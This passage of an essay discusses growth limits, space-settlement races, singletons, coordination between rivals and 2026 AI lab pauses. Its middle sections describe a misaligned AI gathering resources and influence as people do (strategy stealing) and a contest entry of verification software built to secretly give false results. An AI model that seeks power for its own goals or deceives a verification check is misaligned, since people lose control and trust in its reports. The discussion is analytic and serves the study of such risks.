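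Hanson answers by asking what gamble someone would accept for such a life. If life B is a trillion times as valuable to someone as life A, that person should trade A for a chance at B at odds of nearly a trillion to one. People refuse such bets partly because they dislike risk. To allow for this, Hanson assumes that wellbeing rises only with the square root of living standards. Even then, a person at subsistence level should turn down a guaranteed twentyfold rise in living standards for the chance to roll 69 ten-sided dice and have living standards 10¹⁴⁰ times higher if every die shows a one. Hanson thinks no experience could be that good for a human being.

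Karnofsky makes the same point with a different example in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, the follow-up to an earlier essay on the limits to growth. He supposes that the best second of someone's life is worth as much as everything the world produces in a year. A year of such seconds would then be worth about 300 million years of current world output. If every atom in the galaxy were a person having such a year, an economy growing at 2% a year would reach that total value in just over 9,000 years. Another 1,200 years of growth would require each of those lives to become 20 billion times better still.

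Karnofsky does not claim to have proved this impossible. He asks why anyone would expect 2% growth to last 10,000 years when it has lasted only a couple of centuries. He thinks it more likely that people or their successors would discover what they value most, arrange matter to provide it, and soon approach the maximum possible value.

Hanson acknowledges that the argument relies on a judgement about how much human beings can enjoy. Business Insider's *Futurist economist predicts permanent slowdown within one million years* quotes a later version from his book *The Age of Em*, which restricts the claim to minds like ours. Minds designed to care enormously about tiny improvements would accept Hanson's dice gamble, and for them value could keep growing. But anyone could produce that growth simply by making minds with stronger preferences, without giving anybody alive today anything better.

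### When people have enough

Economists usually assume people always want more of something. Noah Smith doubts this will stay true. He expects growth to end when people are satisfied, and thinks they will probably get there by changing their own desires, which he considers easier than supplying ever more virtual goods. People who could choose their desires might choose to be content with what they had.

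Demand for ordinary goods could level off much sooner. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, and argues from this that demand would not run out quickly. But if output doubled every year, it would grow tenfold in less than three and a half years and a hundredfold in less than seven. A hundredfold increase would leave plenty for custom-built mansions and round-the-clock care. An industrial explosion could therefore satisfy most present material wants before waste heat became a serious problem, unless new products created new wants just as quickly.

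Satisfied customers would also limit some contests, but not all of them. If people wanted no more parcels, the delivery contract that North and South compete for would stop growing in value, and so would the amount worth spending to win it. But a state that feared its neighbour could still want a larger army after its citizens had everything they wanted, and people who compete for status want more than others have, however much that is.

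## The race to settle space, and agents that grow only to grow

People who had all they wanted might stop expanding, but anyone who kept going could claim the stars left unclaimed. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson works out what kind of settlers would win a race to settle space and what they would do with the resources they found.

### Hanson's colonisation model

The model treats space as a desert with scattered oases, such as stars. A seed, a spacecraft that can build a colony from local materials, lands at an oasis and starts to grow. The colony eventually uses its resources to launch more seeds, and those that survive land at new oases. Whoever lands first keeps the oasis. Hanson argues that nobody could enforce a claim to an empty star system, especially against seeds travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light.

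Each colony decides how long to grow before it launches, how fast and how far to send its seeds, and how well to protect them. Suppose seeds fly at half the speed of light and half of them fail every 10 light-years. A colony that sends eight seeds 30 light-years can then expect one to arrive. The table gives three choices for a colony whose growth slows after 20 years. The numbers are only illustrative.

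| Years of growth before launch | Seeds launched | Distance at which one survives | Years of growth and flight | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 10 light-years | 30 | 33% of light speed |
| 20 | 8 | 30 light-years | 80 | 37.5% |
| 40 | 16 | 40 light-years | 120 | 33% |

Colonies that wait 20 years advance fastest, so they come to occupy the frontier. To stay there, they have to send their seeds far, despite the risk. If they sent their eight seeds only 20 light-years, two would survive and their numbers would double each generation, but they would advance at only 33% of light speed. After 1,000 years they would be about 40 light-years behind, and rivals would already occupy the best oases ahead. Hanson proves more generally that, at a stable frontier, an average of only one of the seeds each oasis launches survives to found a new colony.

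The race burns resources because a colony at a frontier oasis puts everything into seeds, nearly all of which may perish. If a plain seed has a one-in-a-trillion chance of surviving a journey, a tougher seed that faces half the risk per light-year has a one-in-a-million chance, so the colony would put up to a million times as many resources into each tougher seed.

Selection can produce this outcome without anyone wanting it, as with the parcel firms that reinvest their profits. Hanson assumes that colonists' values vary, that colonies act on those values, and that descendants largely inherit them. Under these assumptions, colonists with other priorities fall behind.

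However, the race might start late. If the risk to seeds is the same on every light-year, frontier colonies launch seeds only once their own growth has begun to slow, as in the table. Hanson infers that settlers with these preferences would not leave the solar system until economic growth here had slowed. The frontier then advances at a constant speed, so the resources within it can grow no faster than the cube of time.

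### Behind the frontier

The region behind the frontier could be surprisingly empty, and energy use there may drop to almost nothing even as the region grows. Colonists who fall behind inherit their ancestors' urge to be first, so they hurry after the frontier instead of building lasting societies. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Settlers use up whatever supports rapid growth and ignore resources that yield returns too slowly, which could include most starlight.

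In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, a later and less technical account, Hanson argues that this changes if some colonists stay behind. A lineage could leave them there and still keep up at the frontier for a long time. The colonists could repopulate the whole region and hold it, because defending it would take far fewer resources than invading it from light-years away. Selection would have little effect on what they did there, so they might build almost anything.

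These conclusions depend on many assumptions, including that technology has stopped improving and is available to nearly everyone, that no seed can reliably travel a million light-years in one voyage, and that the settlers have escaped central control. Hanson thinks they could escape it once growth at home slows and enough settlers, with varied aims, are far enough away. He gives at least a 5% chance that all this will apply to at least 5% of our descendants in a million years. He largely leaves out slower waves of settlers, who might use what the fastest ones ignored. A wave moving at 79% of the first one's speed would cover about half as much space in the same time.

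### Locusts and Eudaimonians

A thought experiment from 2012 is about how much a civilisation with other goals would have to give up to keep pace with one that cares only about expanding as fast as possible. The two civilisations, the Eudaimonians and the Locusts, start near each other and expand into an otherwise empty universe. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives. If they stop at every star to build a good society, they fall behind. But they could send out the same probes as the Locusts, race to the most distant galaxies they can reach, and only then start building.

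The Eudaimonians' probes would have to carry instructions for what to do at the end. Any such probe already needs a huge store of technical and astronomical data, so the instructions might add a billionth to the data and slow the probe by a trillionth. Over 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would fall behind by a hundredth of a light-year, or about four days, which would matter less than random differences between routes.

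In an endless universe, even that handicap would eventually decide the race. But the expansion of the universe limits how far any probe can get, so selection has limited time to work. It may also have little variation to work on. Probes can compare copies of their software and correct errors, so accidental changes of goal should be far rarer than mutations in living things.

The Eudaimonians would burn some resources for speed, but less and less as the universe filled up. Burning a star early may help them claim thousands of others. They would keep a star at the edge of the reachable universe because burning it couldn't help them claim anything, whereas the Locusts would burn it for even the smallest chance of another gain.

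The plan requires patience, and agents that want to enjoy some of their resources on the way do worse. Suppose two lines of colonies are identical except that one diverts 10% of its resources to enjoyment at every stop. After 20 stops, it is 12% as large as the other, and after 5,000 stops its relative size is practically zero. If it diverts only a billionth at each stop, it is only about 0.0005% smaller after 5,000 stops. How far less patient agents fall behind therefore depends heavily on the number of stops.

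### Long jumps and few generations

Sandberg's *Space races* (2018) considers journeys with very few stops, starting from his earlier design with Armstrong, in which probes fly directly from one solar system to every reachable galaxy. Hanson assumes that no seed can travel a million light-years at once, so crossing 5 billion light-years would take at least 5,000 generations. The direct design needs only one generation, so selection has almost nothing to act on.

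A few stops can still be worthwhile, because the expansion of the universe gradually slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies around it. A probe launched at half the speed of light can reach galaxies up to about 4 billion light-years away. Stopping every billion years to regain speed extends its range by 86%. With stops that often, a journey of 5 billion light-years would take fewer than 20 of them.

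Sandberg's model supports the claim that resources bring an advantage. When two groups start from the same place with the same technology and can see each other's plans, the richer one wins because it can send the same probes to the same places at higher speed. A poorer group can catch up by collecting resources first. In one of his examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources sends a probe that takes 240 years to reach a destination 200 light-years away. Its poorer rival would take 361 years if it launched at once. If the rival first spreads to nearby stars and uses their energy for a faster launch, it arrives after 214 years. The rival needs at least seven years of gathering to win, but if it gathers for more than 40, the richer group's head start is too long.

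Competition can also reward waiting. Over a billion light-years, a speed gain of one part in a billion makes up for a year's delay. Rivals who expect better engines may therefore wait until technology stops improving, although a weaker group might try to leave early and in secret.

### The price of the last few per cent of speed

How much of the universe a race would burn depends on what extra speed is worth. In Sandberg's model, a civilisation makes a share f of its available mass into probes and converts the rest entirely into energy to launch them. Accelerating one kilogram of probe to speed v takes 1/√(1 − v²/c²) − 1 kilograms of converted mass, where c is the speed of light. Setting the energy needed equal to the energy available gives

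v = c × √(1 − f²).

| Share of mass made into probes | Mass burnt per kilogram of probe | Speed, as a share of light speed | Delay behind a light signal over a billion light-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 kg | 86.6% | 155 million years |
| 10% | 9 kg | 99.5% | 5 million years |
| 1% | 99 kg | 99.995% | 50,000 years |
| 0.1% | 999 kg | 99.99995% | 500 years |

Each row takes roughly ten times as much energy as the one above it. The first increase shortens the journey by 150 million years, the next by 5 million, and the last by less than 50,000, or 0.005%.

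Sandberg concludes that even a very aggressive civilisation would waste little. At 96% of light speed, the mass of one solar system could send at least 5,000 tonnes of probes to every star in the reachable universe. Higher speeds would take more mass, but the radius of the region that supplies it grows only with the cube root of the energy. At an extreme speed, a probe's collisions with the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang would start to create particles. Even then, the region would be only 464 times as wide as at 87% of light speed.

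Other limits would probably apply long before that. The thin gas between stars hits a fast probe like a beam of radiation, and a cube one metre across would reach the melting point of iron at about 99.7% of light speed. A long, thin probe could go faster, but it might still hit dust. A probe also has to brake, and even with a perfect rocket, it must start 3.7 times as heavy as its payload to stop from 87% of light speed, and 20 times as heavy to stop from 99.5%.

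Writers who expect a wasteful race start from the same physics but focus on who arrives first. Over a million light-years, a probe at 99.9% of light speed arrives about 9,000 years before one at 99% and needs 3.5 times the energy. That lead is less than 1% of the journey time, but it could be long enough to claim a large part of a galaxy. As in any winner-takes-all contest, each rival might therefore burn whole stars to get slightly ahead, and the others would respond by burning more.

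The right conclusion depends partly on whether speed has a firm limit. If heat and dust stop everyone at the same speed, burning more mass gains nothing. If heavier shielding always allows a little more speed, the race can go on longer. Sandberg accepts that rivals at the limit might still gamble by launching extra probes, like people buying lottery tickets. He also warns that settlers who lose contact before agreeing on rules could waste a great deal. Energy may be far more useful in the distant future, when the universe is colder, and he cites an estimate that using it too early could make it 10³⁰ times less useful.

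### Expanding now and spending later

The Eudaimonians' plan is an example of a more general idea that the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019) describes in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. The assumption is that for any strategy an AI with the wrong goals could use to influence the distant future, a similarly sized group of people could use an equivalent one to gain similar influence. This influence has to be flexible, so that the group can decide later what to do with it.

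Suppose one AI wants paperclips and another wants happy people. Both need energy, factories and safety from attack, so they can behave identically until they use what they have gathered. Neither therefore has an advantage, and each can expect to keep roughly its starting share. Competition would then force both to expand without changing what either ultimately wants. Both would expand in order to spend their resources eventually, because resources they never spend are useless to them.

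Wei Dai, replying to Christiano, objects to expecting this by default, because people may not understand an AI's subtler strategies well enough to copy them. Many people also care less about the distant future than an AI might, so they would start with a smaller stake in it. Christiano considers this a one-time loss that leaves the basic argument intact, but he shares a related worry that people might hand their resources to an AI with other goals because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

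Another objection is that keeping one's goals takes effort. An agent that wants its successors to share its values has to check every new design, and it may hesitate to send copies where it can't supervise them. An agent that accepts any powerful successor can experiment freely and spread faster. Competition would then favour agents that care less about what their successors want, and values would keep changing. The "locked" copies in Harris's model avoid this drift, but they design almost nothing new.

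### Rivals who would not agree to stop

An analysis from 2025 distinguishes races that every party would like to stop from conflicts with rivals who enjoy the race itself. For example, suppose the paperclip maker and the Eudaimonians compete for 100 galaxies and burn 40 of them for speed. Each ends up with 30 instead of 50. Both would gain by slowing down, and the only difficulty is making a deal that both can trust.

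A rival with locust-like values has no reason to accept a deal to slow down. The Eudaimonians consider burning a galaxy for slightly more speed a waste, but speed is the Locusts' whole purpose. The Eudaimonians also can't fully copy the Locusts' strategy, because burning every galaxy would leave nothing for happy people to live on. The same problem could arise in an arms race if the Locusts liked building weapons and the Eudaimonians had to match them.

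Strategy stealing can fail against less extreme rivals too. An agent that refuses to lie, cheat or steal can't copy a rival that does. If the most effective strategy involves tyranny or suffering, an agent that wants to prevent them would defeat its own purpose by copying it. People with biological bodies need protection that machines don't. Some values may be easier to spread by persuasion than others. An agent that never stops to reflect may act sooner than one that does, even if it later proves wrong by its own standards.

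How Locusts would arise is unclear. Launching the first probes would take a huge effort, and few people would support a project whose only purpose was to repeat itself. Selection could still gradually produce something similar if agents that valued resources for their own sake did slightly better than agents that wanted them for something else. That would require many generations and imperfect copying, so it is more plausible in Hanson's model than in Sandberg's.

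Even if Locusts existed, they might struggle to take anything from settlers who arrived first. Attackers would have to bring weapons across light-years, while defenders could draw on a whole star system. Sandberg adds that owners could destroy their resources instead of surrendering them, so an invader would use up its own resources on the attack and gain none. The threat would deter an invader that wanted the resources, but not one that mainly wanted to destroy a rival. Defence could also be difficult if the most efficient structures, such as huge solar collectors, were too large to dodge incoming weapons.

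Strong defences would protect the galaxies the Eudaimonians already hold, but they would not end the race for empty ones. They could even intensify it, because whoever reached a galaxy first would then keep it for good.

### Why other civilisations might be out of sight

If competition usually drove technological civilisations to expand without end, some older ones should have had time to spread very far, but nobody has found any. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, propose a model in which many expanding civilisations exist but we can't see them yet. In this model, "grabby" civilisations expand at a common speed, visibly change the regions they control, and stop only where they meet one another. No other civilisation can develop independently inside those regions.

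The model has three parameters: the speed of expansion, how often such civilisations appear, and how strongly their appearance depends on time. The third is determined by the number of "hard steps" in evolution, which are so unlikely that most planets never complete them. The chance of completing n hard steps within time T is proportional to Tⁿ. With n = 6, the middle estimate, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is a million times as likely to produce advanced life.

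Humans seem to have appeared early. About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, and some last roughly 2,000 times as long. If there are at least three hard steps, or if some planets stay habitable for more than 50 billion years, over 99% of advanced life should appear after today. Hanson and colleagues explain our early appearance by proposing that grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, so any civilisation that arises independently has to do so before then.

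"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" estimates that grabby civilisations already control 40% to 50% of the universe and that we could meet one in about 200 million to 2 billion years. We don't see them because they expand almost as fast as their light travels. If one starts a billion light-years away and expands at half the speed of light, we can see it for a billion years before it arrives. At 90% of the speed of light, we can see it for only about 110 million years. At that speed, most observers who could see the civilisation coming would soon be inside its territory, so a typical early observer sees an empty sky.

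These figures come from a model, not from observing any civilisation. Hanson and colleagues assume that some civilisations expand, because species, cultures and organisations on Earth tend to spread into new territory. They estimate how often grabby civilisations appear by treating the present as a typical date for one to begin. Because the model assumes expansion, it isn't independent evidence that competition leads to expansion. Life may instead be so rare that no other civilisation is within sight, which would explain the empty sky equally well.

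We also can't tell directly from an empty sky whether civilisations are rare or rarely expand. *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates* (2021) writes the rate at which expanding civilisations appear as γq, where γ is the rate at which civilisations at our stage appear and q is the fraction of them that go on to expand. Halving either number has the same effect on what we see. To learn about q, the paper has to add the disputed principle that our own existence favours theories with more observers like us.

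If civilisations are rare, the silence is little evidence of what they do, but if they are common, nearly all of them must stop growing early or never start. By Hanson and colleagues' estimates, if quiet civilisations last a million years on average, we should expect even one other civilisation to have ever existed in our galaxy only if fewer than about one in 10,000 become grabby.

### Searches for waste heat

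Astronomers can test part of the claim because energy use produces heat. A civilisation that captured much of a galaxy's starlight would release that energy as infrared radiation, typically at a few hundred degrees above absolute zero. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. II* (2014) searched the WISE infrared telescope's all-sky catalogue for this radiation and concluded that civilisations using the energy of a whole galaxy are very rare in the local universe.

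Part III of *The Ĝ Infrared Search* (2015) reports a search of about 100,000 objects. The search found no clearly resolved galaxy in which more than 85% of the starlight could be powering alien industry. The researchers expected to lower this limit to 50% after a closer look at 50 unusual galaxies. The limits are loose because natural dust also absorbs starlight and glows in the infrared. A civilisation using a tenth of its galaxy's light, which would be billions of times the Sun's output, could easily have escaped notice.

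The astronomer Lacki later searched roughly three million galaxies, according to Part V of *The Ĝ Infrared Search* (2026). The search could have detected a galaxy like ours up to about 2.3 billion light-years away. Lacki found nothing and concluded that civilisations on this scale effectively do not exist in the observable universe. But according to Part V, the result rules out only galaxies that are completely enclosed and very cold.

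*WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* (2026) uses a rule for interpreting searches that find nothing. If a search would have found a signal in any of N galaxies but finds none, the share of galaxies with that signal is below about 3/N, with 95% confidence. For three million galaxies, that is one in a million. The rule does not apply to signals too weak for the search to detect.

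Searches of single stars have produced some candidates. In 1998 Hanson cited a survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars, which found that surrounding matter intercepted less than 1% of each star's light. Project Hephaistos later checked about five million stars within roughly 1,000 light-years for heat from partial Dyson spheres (incomplete Dyson swarms). In 2024 the project reported seven candidates, all small, cool stars with more infrared radiation than expected.

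The likely explanation is now that distant, dusty galaxies happen to lie behind the seven candidates. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026) cites an estimate that such galaxies are common enough to explain all seven by chance. Closer study of two candidates found background objects, and the James Webb Space Telescope observed two more. *Project Hephaistos* (2026) now treats background galaxies as the leading explanation for all seven and for three more candidates. A companion *Project Hephaistos* paper (2026) notes that earlier limits on partial spheres were weak unless the sphere covered most of its star, because young stars wrapped in dust look similar.

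These results count against the view that civilisations are common and normally keep increasing their energy use. If its energy use had kept growing at 3% a year, a civilisation only about 1,000 years ahead of ours would need a star's whole output, so it should be easy to detect. The results are weaker evidence against expansion that uses little energy in any one place. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines could spread without leaving a strong signature. If so, an empty-looking sky would not rule them out.

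Hanson's wildfire might also be hard to find this way, because the region behind it could look much like untouched space. His model does predict a wall of activity at the frontier and a shortage of whatever resources allow the fastest growth. Nobody yet knows which resources those are, so astronomers can't check for the shortage.

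## Whether rivals can agree to stop

People might find a way to stop competing, though nobody knows whether other civilisations did. Step 3 of the argument, that rivals who hold back lose ground, could fail in several ways. A single power could forbid the competition, or several powers could make an agreement that none of them would gain by breaking. Slower actors could also keep what they have if their property rights were secure or their defences were too strong for faster rivals to overcome.

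### What it takes to keep an agreement

In the contest for a $1 million contract, North and South end up spending $250,000 each, and each can expect a profit of $250,000. If they agreed to spend only $100,000 each, both would still win half the time and could expect $400,000. But if South kept to the agreement, North would do best to break it and spend $216,000. It would then win 68% of the time and could expect $468,000, while South's expected profit would fall to $216,000.

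A deposit that North would lose if caught cheating could remove the temptation. North gains about $68,000 by cheating, so the deposit would have to be larger than that, and twice as large again if inspectors catch only half of all cheating. Real firms would also need permission to make such an agreement, because competition law usually forbids rivals to coordinate their bids.

If the contract comes up every year, the firms may not need a deposit. South could respond to cheating by going back to $250,000 for good, which would leave North $150,000 a year worse off than under the agreement. Cheating would then pay only if North valued next year's profit at less than about a third of this year's. This threat works only if South notices the cheating and there is a next round. In a contest for permanent control of everything, the loser cannot retaliate. An agreement also needs rivals who would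 like to slow down, and rivals with locust-like values would not want to.

### Bostrom's case for a singleton

In his 2004 paper, Bostrom imagines digital minds that pay specialists to perform more and more of their mental functions, from arithmetic to personal decisions, because specialists do so more cheaply. Minds that do everything themselves lose business. The economy could end up rich and busy but contain no conscious beings.

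Bostrom thinks trying to prevent such minds from arising would fail, because some people alive today would happily copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead, and because minds can change unpredictably as they learn and upgrade themselves. Only a society that banned all experiments could prevent them. The alternative is to change the incentives, for example by taxing outsourcing and subsidising minds that keep the qualities people value.

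A country that slows its own growth while others don't falls behind. Suppose two equal economies both grow by 3% a year until one adopts a tax that lowers its growth to 2%. After 200 years with the tax, it produces only about 12% of their combined output. A government that foresaw this might drop the tax much sooner. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could keep such a policy, because it has no outside competitors. It would also have to prevent internal challengers from forming.

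Bostrom argues only that we have no strong reason to be confident that unguided competition would preserve what people value, not that it would destroy it. He uses "singleton" broadly, to include a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance of leading powers, and even a shared moral code that provides for its own enforcement. An agreement among all the major powers would therefore count if it were binding enough.

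### Keeping what you own

The country with the tax loses share as its neighbour grows, but if property rights were secure, it could keep what it already owns and go on as before. Bostrom doubts that they would be secure enough, because much richer rivals could seize property by force or lobby for laws that favour them. The slower group's descendants might also abandon its values. Even if millions of people wanted a less competitive way of life to survive, each might leave the others to pay for it.

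States have sometimes dropped out of an arms race safely. Costa Rica has had no army since 1948 and still has its territory. But it belongs to a regional defence treaty, so its safety has depended partly on other countries' armies.

Property rights protect only what somebody owns, and most of what a growing civilisation could use has no owner. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states from claiming territory in space, but it does not clearly settle who may use the materials there.

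### Assadi's three ways out

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi asks whether competition will lead the world somewhere almost nobody would have chosen. One precedent is the rise of farming. Early farmers were worse fed and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, although nobody had chosen this for humanity.

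Modern states seem to have more freedom to adopt policies that put them at a disadvantage. Many restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, even though nuclear power is generally safer and the restrictions probably make these states less competitive. Assadi warns that this freedom may not last. Technology has recently changed too fast for selection to eliminate practices that make states less competitive, and selection would have more time to do so if progress slowed.

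A world government could forbid practices that give an advantage but that nobody wants. Societies have become larger and more connected over time, which makes a world government look more likely, but no state has ever ruled the whole world. Countries might form one voluntarily, although today's global institutions mostly rely on incentives such as aid and market access. Or one country might conquer the rest after a burst of growth. The Industrial Revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to 15%, and Assadi suggests a similar acceleration could raise a country's share from 15% to 95%. At 30% annual growth, against 3% elsewhere, that increase would take about 20 years. But other countries might speed up too, and a much poorer state can protect itself with nuclear weapons.

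Rivals could coordinate strongly without a central ruler. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day. They monitored one another, so they needed no outside authority to prevent overfishing. States have also cooperated to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Both cases may have been easier than restraining AI competition, because the fishers met every day and no country could have gained world power by making more of these chemicals.

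If defence is strong enough, groups that grow slowly can ignore their competitors. Hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands kept their way of life partly because farmers could not reach them. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will leave groups of galaxies unable to affect one another. But a group that wants to live as it likes after that must compete successfully until then, which may take enormous patience.

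Assadi combines these possibilities into a minimum probability. If the world can avoid an unchosen future only through one of the three, the chance of such a future is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defence),

where each probability assumes that the earlier routes have failed. Someone who gives each route a 50% chance should therefore put the risk at 12.5% or more. To get the minimum below 1%, they would have to give each route nearly an 80% chance. It is only a minimum because a world government, for example, might exist and still choose badly or collapse.

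However, growth could end even in a future that nobody chose. Assadi considers the possibility that technology stops advancing and competition keeps the same practices in place indefinitely. Rivals could then be stuck in a contest that none of them wants, even though total resource use has stopped rising.

### How AI could make promises easier to check

Two countries may fail to reach an agreement that would benefit both. Suppose they claim the same territory and agree that one has a 60% chance of winning a war over it. They could divide the territory 60:40 and avoid fighting. But the stronger country might then use its gains to demand more, so the weaker one may prefer to fight now. In other cases, countries may disagree about the odds, because each keeps evidence of its army's strength secret to avoid revealing how to defeat it.

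Assadi suggests several technical remedies. Cryptographic methods might let a country prove one fact about its weapons without revealing anything else. AI advisers could help leaders foresee the consequences of a war and work through complicated bargains. Countries could place large sums in escrow, as some researchers have proposed for climate treaties, and lose the money if they broke the agreement. Rivals might even jointly build "treaty bots", robots that would enforce a treaty without waiting for either side's permission.

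Each side would have to trust the jointly built machine. In a 2015 programming competition, entrants had to write software for checking nuclear warheads that appeared to work correctly but secretly gave false results. The winning program could identify an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead, so a country could have received credit for dismantling fakes.

Some writers expect advanced AI systems to cooperate easily by showing one another their code. Assadi doubts this, because systems like today's neural networks may be almost as hard for an AI to read as a brain is for a person. Technology could also improve deception as much as inspection. These doubts matter less for promises about physical things. Inspectors can count chips or measure a data centre's electricity supply without understanding the AI inside, although they may not find a hidden site.

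### A singleton could still expand

Removing rivals would remove the pressure to keep up with them, but a singleton might want more resources for its own purposes. Bostrom discusses one that settles space. It would build a desire to obey its basic laws into every group of colonists and require them to pass that desire on to their descendants. It could postpone most settlement until this worked reliably. Bostrom hopes the singleton would prevent a first-come-first-served race from wasting the resources of space, but it could still use those resources itself.

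A singleton could at least expand using fewer resources. The paperclip maker and the Eudaimonians burnt 40 of their 100 galaxies to get ahead of each other, and a singleton would have no such reason to burn any. If its goals could be satisfied, it could also stop altogether without anyone taking advantage of it. But even a contented singleton might keep growing out of fear. Assadi notes that the problem of competition returns whenever civilisations from two planets meet, so a singleton that expected such a meeting might want to gain strength beforehand.

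### The danger of tyranny

The lack of outside rivals would also make a bad singleton hard to replace. Bostrom acknowledges that creating one could make an oppressive regime global and permanent. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that a worldwide totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and that its elites would see no better society to compare it with. Such a state could protect itself by avoiding nearly all change.

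AI could make a singleton's rule last longer. Human rulers die, and their successors often want something else. AI systems need not age, could copy a detailed set of goals without errors, and could return to an earlier version if those goals drifted. This would help people keep a good agreement, but it would also preserve a tyrant's orders or an honest mistake about what is valuable. If the founders made growth the goal, the singleton could keep pursuing it long after everyone else regretted it.

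Hanson has suggested that a world government without competitors might slowly decay, as many old organisations do. Competition could then return after a long and badly governed peace. Assadi thinks coordination among several powers may be more promising than a world government, partly because a world government could become tyrannical.

### The pauses of 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models to improve safety and security. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the company said the pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards.

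On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic will extend it if safety work has not progressed enough. Amodei called the delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

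Anthropic is postponing one training run, but its other research continues. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect the postponement to make little difference. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that it delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days in the group's model, which probably underestimates the delay slightly.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help make later models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would make all leading companies wait 60 to 90 days. Such waits have a larger effect because they apply to every new model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, and Lifland estimated the delay to two other milestones.

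| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | AI does all AI research | about 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |
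| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | AI does all AI research | about 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |

Gould and Bostock explain that the delays are short because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. All the figures depend on one group's view of how AI will speed up research, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is large.

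### What one company's restraint can prove

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that restraint can spread through a "race to the top". When job candidates choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies often become more interested in the practice. There is some evidence for this, since OpenAI followed Anthropic in promising to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. But in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says neither company has fully provided that access, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

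Outsiders also can't easily check a delay. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see when training starts. The company had already told investors in October that it was delaying the run by more than a month, and it kept releasing products in the meantime. The blogger still believes the delay took place, because a false statement to investors would carry legal risk.

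The delay did not visibly hurt Anthropic in the short term. Its shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, although index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons. According to Amodei, an earlier decision to hold back its Mythos model from February to June probably lost the company much of a several-month lead. That supports step 3 in a narrow sense, since the company lost ground, but it still went on to have the largest stock-market listing on record. A company can evidently survive a short pause, but we can't infer from this what would happen if it stopped for years, or whether its rivals would stop too.

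Amodei rejects a full halt. In his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined. His answer would show whether he opposes a halt because he fears others won't stop or because he thinks nobody should.

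Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. He proposes that America pause AI research soon to show China that it is serious, and resume only if negotiations fail, going as slowly as it can without losing. Amodei also supports coordination with China, but wants to keep restricting its access to advanced chips.

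### What the limits would measure

On the day Amodei announced the delay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold. The first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Common standards would let a company be careful without losing ground to its rivals, which is the purpose of a binding agreement.

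Altman and Brockman suggest using perplexity, alongside other tests, to decide where the thresholds lie. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words (or parts of words) that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1 in 10 has a perplexity of 10, and one that gives each a probability of 1 in 5 has a perplexity of 5. Lower perplexity is better. It is easy to calculate, but companies can compare results only if they test their models on the same text and count words in the same way.

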